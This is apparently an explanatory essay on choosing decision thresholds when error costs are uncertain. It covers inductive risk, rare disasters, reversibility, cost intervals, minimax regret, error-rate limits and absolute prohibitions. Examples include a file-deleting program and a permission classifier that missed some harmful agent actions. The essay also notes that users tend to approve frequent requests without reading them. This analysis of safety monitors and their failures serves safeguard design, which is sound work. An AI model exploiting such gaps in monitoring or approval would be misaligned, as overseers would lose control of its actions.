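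Families may see the two errors differently. A false finding could give one family unrealistic hope and lead another to end treatment for fear the patient is suffering. Birch therefore wants the software to report a probability instead of a yes or no. The study counted a result as positive if chance would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. By a formula Birch recommends, a result at this limit is at most 2.5 times as probable in a patient who is responding as in one who isn't. If the doctor first put the probability that the patient is responding at 10%, the result raises that to at most 21%, so a plain "yes" would be very misleading.

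This doesn't remove all value judgments. Birch advises doctors to start from the highest realistic estimate of how common such patients are, arguing that an underestimate would be worse than an overestimate. Wandrey (2025), in *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, worries about letting a patient's preferences influence the methods of an individual test.

The AI system in Birch's proposal doesn't decide anything, but a system that acts can't avoid making decisions. Whenever the file program deletes a file or leaves it alone, it in effect applies a threshold, even if nobody chose one. The program could report every probability to the user and wait for an answer, but people who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

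Having to act does remove Jeffrey's original difficulty, though. The hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is safe has many uses, but injecting a particular child is a single action with its own consequences. Likewise, the file program might compress a file it considers disposable, move it to the recycle bin or erase it, and each action can have its own threshold, in line with Jeffrey's second suggestion of a separate decision for each use. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) discusses a similar example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in which a program that detects human shapes can be less accurate if it switches on an office light than if it helps a self-driving car avoid collisions. But the system still needs a cost for each action, and in a novel case that cost may be unknown.

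### Rare disasters and the average mistake

In the threshold rule, the cost of a false inclusion is the expected cost given that the inclusion is wrong. A rare disaster can make up most of that cost, as in the example of the permission classifier's misses.

Suppose a false exclusion costs 1. A false inclusion usually costs 1 as well, but with probability q it causes a disaster that costs 10,000. Then

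C_FI = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 10,000.

| Probability q that a false inclusion is a disaster | Expected cost of a false inclusion | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 0.917 |
| 1% | 101 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 1,001 | 0.999 |

When q is 1%, ordinary mistakes contribute about 1 to the expected cost and disasters contribute 100. A developer who knew only about the ordinary mistakes would correctly estimate the cost of 99 out of 100 false inclusions but set the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.990.

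Samples don't help much in estimating q. If q is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that 100 false inclusions will contain no disaster. By the formula Brom used for accuracy, it takes about 3,000 false inclusions without a disaster to be 95% sure that q is below 0.1%. Even if all nine actions that Anthropic's permission classifier missed had been harmless, q could be as high as 28% at the same level of confidence.

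A larger sample of familiar cases wouldn't let us estimate the cost of errors in unforeseen ones, because whatever makes a case novel may also change what can go wrong. Someone could examine 3,000 badly folded burritos without learning how likely a burrito made by an unfamiliar process is to be poisonous.

### How far an estimate can go

Still, few cases are new in every respect. Even if nobody foresaw that the kitchen robot would throw out the crockery, its developers could know roughly what household objects cost and that people rarely get things back from a rubbish dump. They can estimate costs for broad categories of action, based on what the action affects, how severe the damage could be and whether anyone can undo it. A new action then gets the estimated cost of its categories. The file program can check whether a backup exists and how many people use a file, even if the file's format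 didn't exist when the program was trained.

*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* points out that in many applications the cost of an error, like the probability, differs from case to case, and that neither is known for a new case. The system therefore has to learn to estimate both.

Reversibility is especially useful because it can limit the harm from a mistake without a list of everything that could go wrong. Suppose the file program moves files to a recycle bin, where the user has 30 days to restore them. Restoring a file takes five minutes, whatever it contains. If the user notices too late in one case out of 1,000, and the harm is then equivalent to losing 10,000 minutes, a wrong deletion loses the user about 15 minutes on average. If leaving a disposable file in place wastes one minute, the threshold for deletion is 0.94. Without the bin, if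 every wrong deletion could lose the user 10,000 minutes, the threshold would be 0.9999.

The developer still has to estimate how often users notice a missing file in time, but that is much easier than estimating what an unknown file is worth. The same approach doesn't work for a program that sends files to other people, because the disclosure can't be undone once the recipients have read them.

A rough estimate may also be enough. Suppose people agree only that the cost ratio is between 10 and 1,000. A case whose odds of being a true instance are above 1,000 to 1 should pass, and one with odds below 10 to 1 should fail. The exact ratio matters only for cases between those odds, which correspond to probabilities of 0.909 and 0.999, and the system can refer those cases to a person if one is available.

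Liu and Zhou (2010), in *Learning with cost intervals*, designed a training method that takes a range of possible costs, for users who can't give a precise cost and may know only that one error is much worse than the other. According to a summary of the paper, it reduced risk by 60% more than a standard method that treats the expected cost as the true cost.

### Where the estimates fail

Estimating costs by category works only if the categories reflect the danger, just as Plaut and colleagues' distance check needs suitable features. Grading harms by severity is similarly limited, because a person or a model has to recognise a harm before grading it. The Manhattan Project scientists could name the disaster that Rudner had in mind, but a harm nobody recognises is left out of the calculation, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

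A developer could add an allowance for harms nobody has thought of, but would have little basis for choosing its size. In the table above, raising q from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the cost of a false inclusion by about 50, and a developer who has never seen a disaster may have no evidence that favours one figure over the other. Quantilizers avoid this choice by limiting every possible cost at once, but how good that limit is depends on the ordinary behaviour they start from.

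Even when people can foresee a harm, they may disagree about how bad it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses limits on the risk that developers of advanced AI may take, mentions the value of a human life, the interests of future generations and the right degree of caution under high uncertainty. It argues for starting this discussion early because it will be difficult. It also warns that risk thresholds may encourage people to produce artificially low risk estimates. That danger seems greatest in novel cases, where there is no record to check an estimate against.

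People who disagree can sometimes each apply their own threshold, as the two hospitals can. But if a program manages a folder that two people share, each deletion affects both. Suppose one user has a cost ratio of 20 and the other 2,000. If a file is disposable with probability 0.99, its odds are 99 to 1, so the first user would delete it and the second would keep it. The ordinary average of the two ratios is 1,010, while the average on a logarithmic scale is 200. The threshold rule doesn't determine which average to use, or whether to average at all. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) make a related objection to Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*. They argue that social values also leave the threshold arbitrary, although people often appeal to them because purely scientific criteria seem to have that problem.

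*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* points out that probabilities and costs can also vary together. Suppose half of the unfamiliar files on a computer are copies, 99% of which are disposable, and half are drafts, 90% of which are disposable. Deleting a needed copy costs 10, and deleting a needed draft costs 1,000. The average of these costs over all the files is 505. But if the program deleted all the files, ten out of every eleven wrong deletions would be drafts, so the average wrong deletion would cost 910. If the program can't tell copies from drafts, it should use 910 in the threshold rule.

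A harder problem is that the same ignorance can distort the estimates of both the probability of a mistake and its cost. A system with no information about botulinum toxin will probably overestimate the chance that a strange burrito is safe and underestimate the harm if it isn't. Suppose it estimates a 0.5% chance of a mistake and a cost of 100, while the true figures are 5% and 1,000. Its expected cost of including the burrito is 0.5, compared with about 1 for excluding it, so it makes the burrito. The true expected cost of including it is 50, which is 100 times the system's figure because each estimate was too low by a factor of ten. If the two errors were unrelated, they would sometimes cancel out, but a missing fact about a danger tends to make both estimates too low.

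### Minimax regret

Some decision rules, such as *minimax regret*, don't require a single figure for the cost. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best choice given the true cost, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose a false exclusion costs 1, and a false inclusion costs somewhere between L and U. Let p again be the probability that the case is a true instance. Including the case is most regrettable if the true cost is U, when it is worse than excluding by (1 − p)U − p. Excluding it is most regrettable if the true cost is L, when it is worse than including by p − (1 − p)L. The rule therefore includes the case when

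(1 − p)U − p ≤ p − (1 − p)L,

which simplifies to

p / (1 − p) ≥ (L + U) / 2.

If the limits are 10 and 1,000, the odds must be at least 505 to 1, which is a threshold of 0.998.

An older rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald, minimises the largest possible expected loss instead of the largest regret. Here it would require odds of 1,000 to 1, because it uses only the highest cost. Jeffrey criticised Wald's rule as extremely pessimistic, since someone who follows it acts as if the world were arranged to harm them as much as possible. He accepted that such caution is sometimes right, but thought nobody had yet explained when to use it.

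Minimax regret is less strict, but it still depends almost entirely on U. Lowering L from 10 to 1 reduces the required odds only from 505 to 500.5, while raising U from 1,000 to 10,000 increases them to 5,005. U is usually the harder limit to estimate in a novel case. If the possible cost has no upper bound, the rule never includes a case that is less than certain. It would have ruled out the first atomic test if the possible harm had no limit, however small the scientists thought the risk was. The required odds also don't depend on how likely the high costs are, so a cost of 10,000 has the same effect whether its probability is one half or one in a billion.

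The rule is more useful when the system's design keeps U low. Suppose users can always restore a deleted file in one to five minutes, and leaving a disposable file in place wastes one minute. The program can then delete any file whose odds of being disposable are at least 3 to 1, whatever the file contains.

### Fixing an error rate

A developer can also choose an acceptable error rate instead of a cost. In *Neyman–Pearson classification*, the developer limits the share of bad cases that the classifier may accept, for example to 1%, and then makes the classifier accept as many good cases as possible within that limit. The method is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis tests it draws on.

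A limit on the share of bad actions the classifier accepts still implies a cost ratio, which depends on how common bad actions are. Suppose raising the limit from 1% to 2% would let the classifier accept another 5% of good actions. If one action in ten is bad, then among 1,000 actions the higher limit lets through one more bad action and 45 more good ones. A developer who keeps the limit at 1% therefore treats a false inclusion as at least 45 times as bad as a false exclusion. If only one action in 1,000 is bad, the same decision implies a ratio of at least about 5,000. A developer who chose 1% because it seemed cautious may not have intended either ratio.

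To enforce the limit, the developer needs a sample of bad cases like those the system will encounter. No such sample exists for harms nobody has foreseen. A classifier that accepts 1% of known poisons might accept every burrito that contains an unknown poison. The error rate also gives a trivial error and a disaster equal weight, as the harm guardrail's single limit does.

Even for ordinary decisions, a low error rate is hard to guarantee. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses labelled cases to choose a threshold for accepting a language model's quick answers, so as to limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With a limit of 5%, the open model Qwen3.5-27B could answer 24.5% of the test decisions this way, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. With a limit of 1%, it could answer none. The method treats related decisions as a group, and it needs about 300 groups of accepted answers to establish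 a 1% limit, even if none of them contains an error. Another model had an error rate of 10.5% under a limit of 10%, which can happen because the guarantee itself has a small chance of failing.

### Absolute prohibitions

An absolute prohibition rules out a harm whatever the benefit, without any estimate of how bad the harm is. This suits harms that everyone wants to prevent but nobody can quantify. An example is Anthropic's rule that auto mode should never approve sending secrets to an outside destination.

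A prohibition is hard to apply when the system can't determine for certain whether an action breaks it. Suppose the file program must never delete the only copy of a document. It can seldom be certain that another copy exists, so if any doubt is enough to forbid a deletion, it will delete almost nothing. If the developer instead allows a deletion when the estimated probability of another copy is at least 99.9%, the prohibition becomes an ordinary threshold with a cost ratio of 999. The risk then adds up over many deletions, as it did over many turns in the exploding bandit.

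A prohibition works better when it refers to something the system can check, such as the location of a file. A program that may delete files only in the temporary folder rarely has to estimate whether a deletion breaks the rule. The rule also protects new kinds of files elsewhere, even if nobody foresaw them or estimated their value. The developer has still made a trade-off, by choosing to keep even the disposable files outside the folder rather than risk losing a needed one. The rule also doesn't protect against a new danger inside the folder, such as another program that has started to keep its only copy of a user's work there.

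Prohibitions can also conflict in ways that nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital's file program must never delete patient records and must never let the records system stop. If records fill the disk faster than anyone expected, the program has to break one of the two rules. Someone must then compare how bad the two outcomes would be to decide which rule takes priority.
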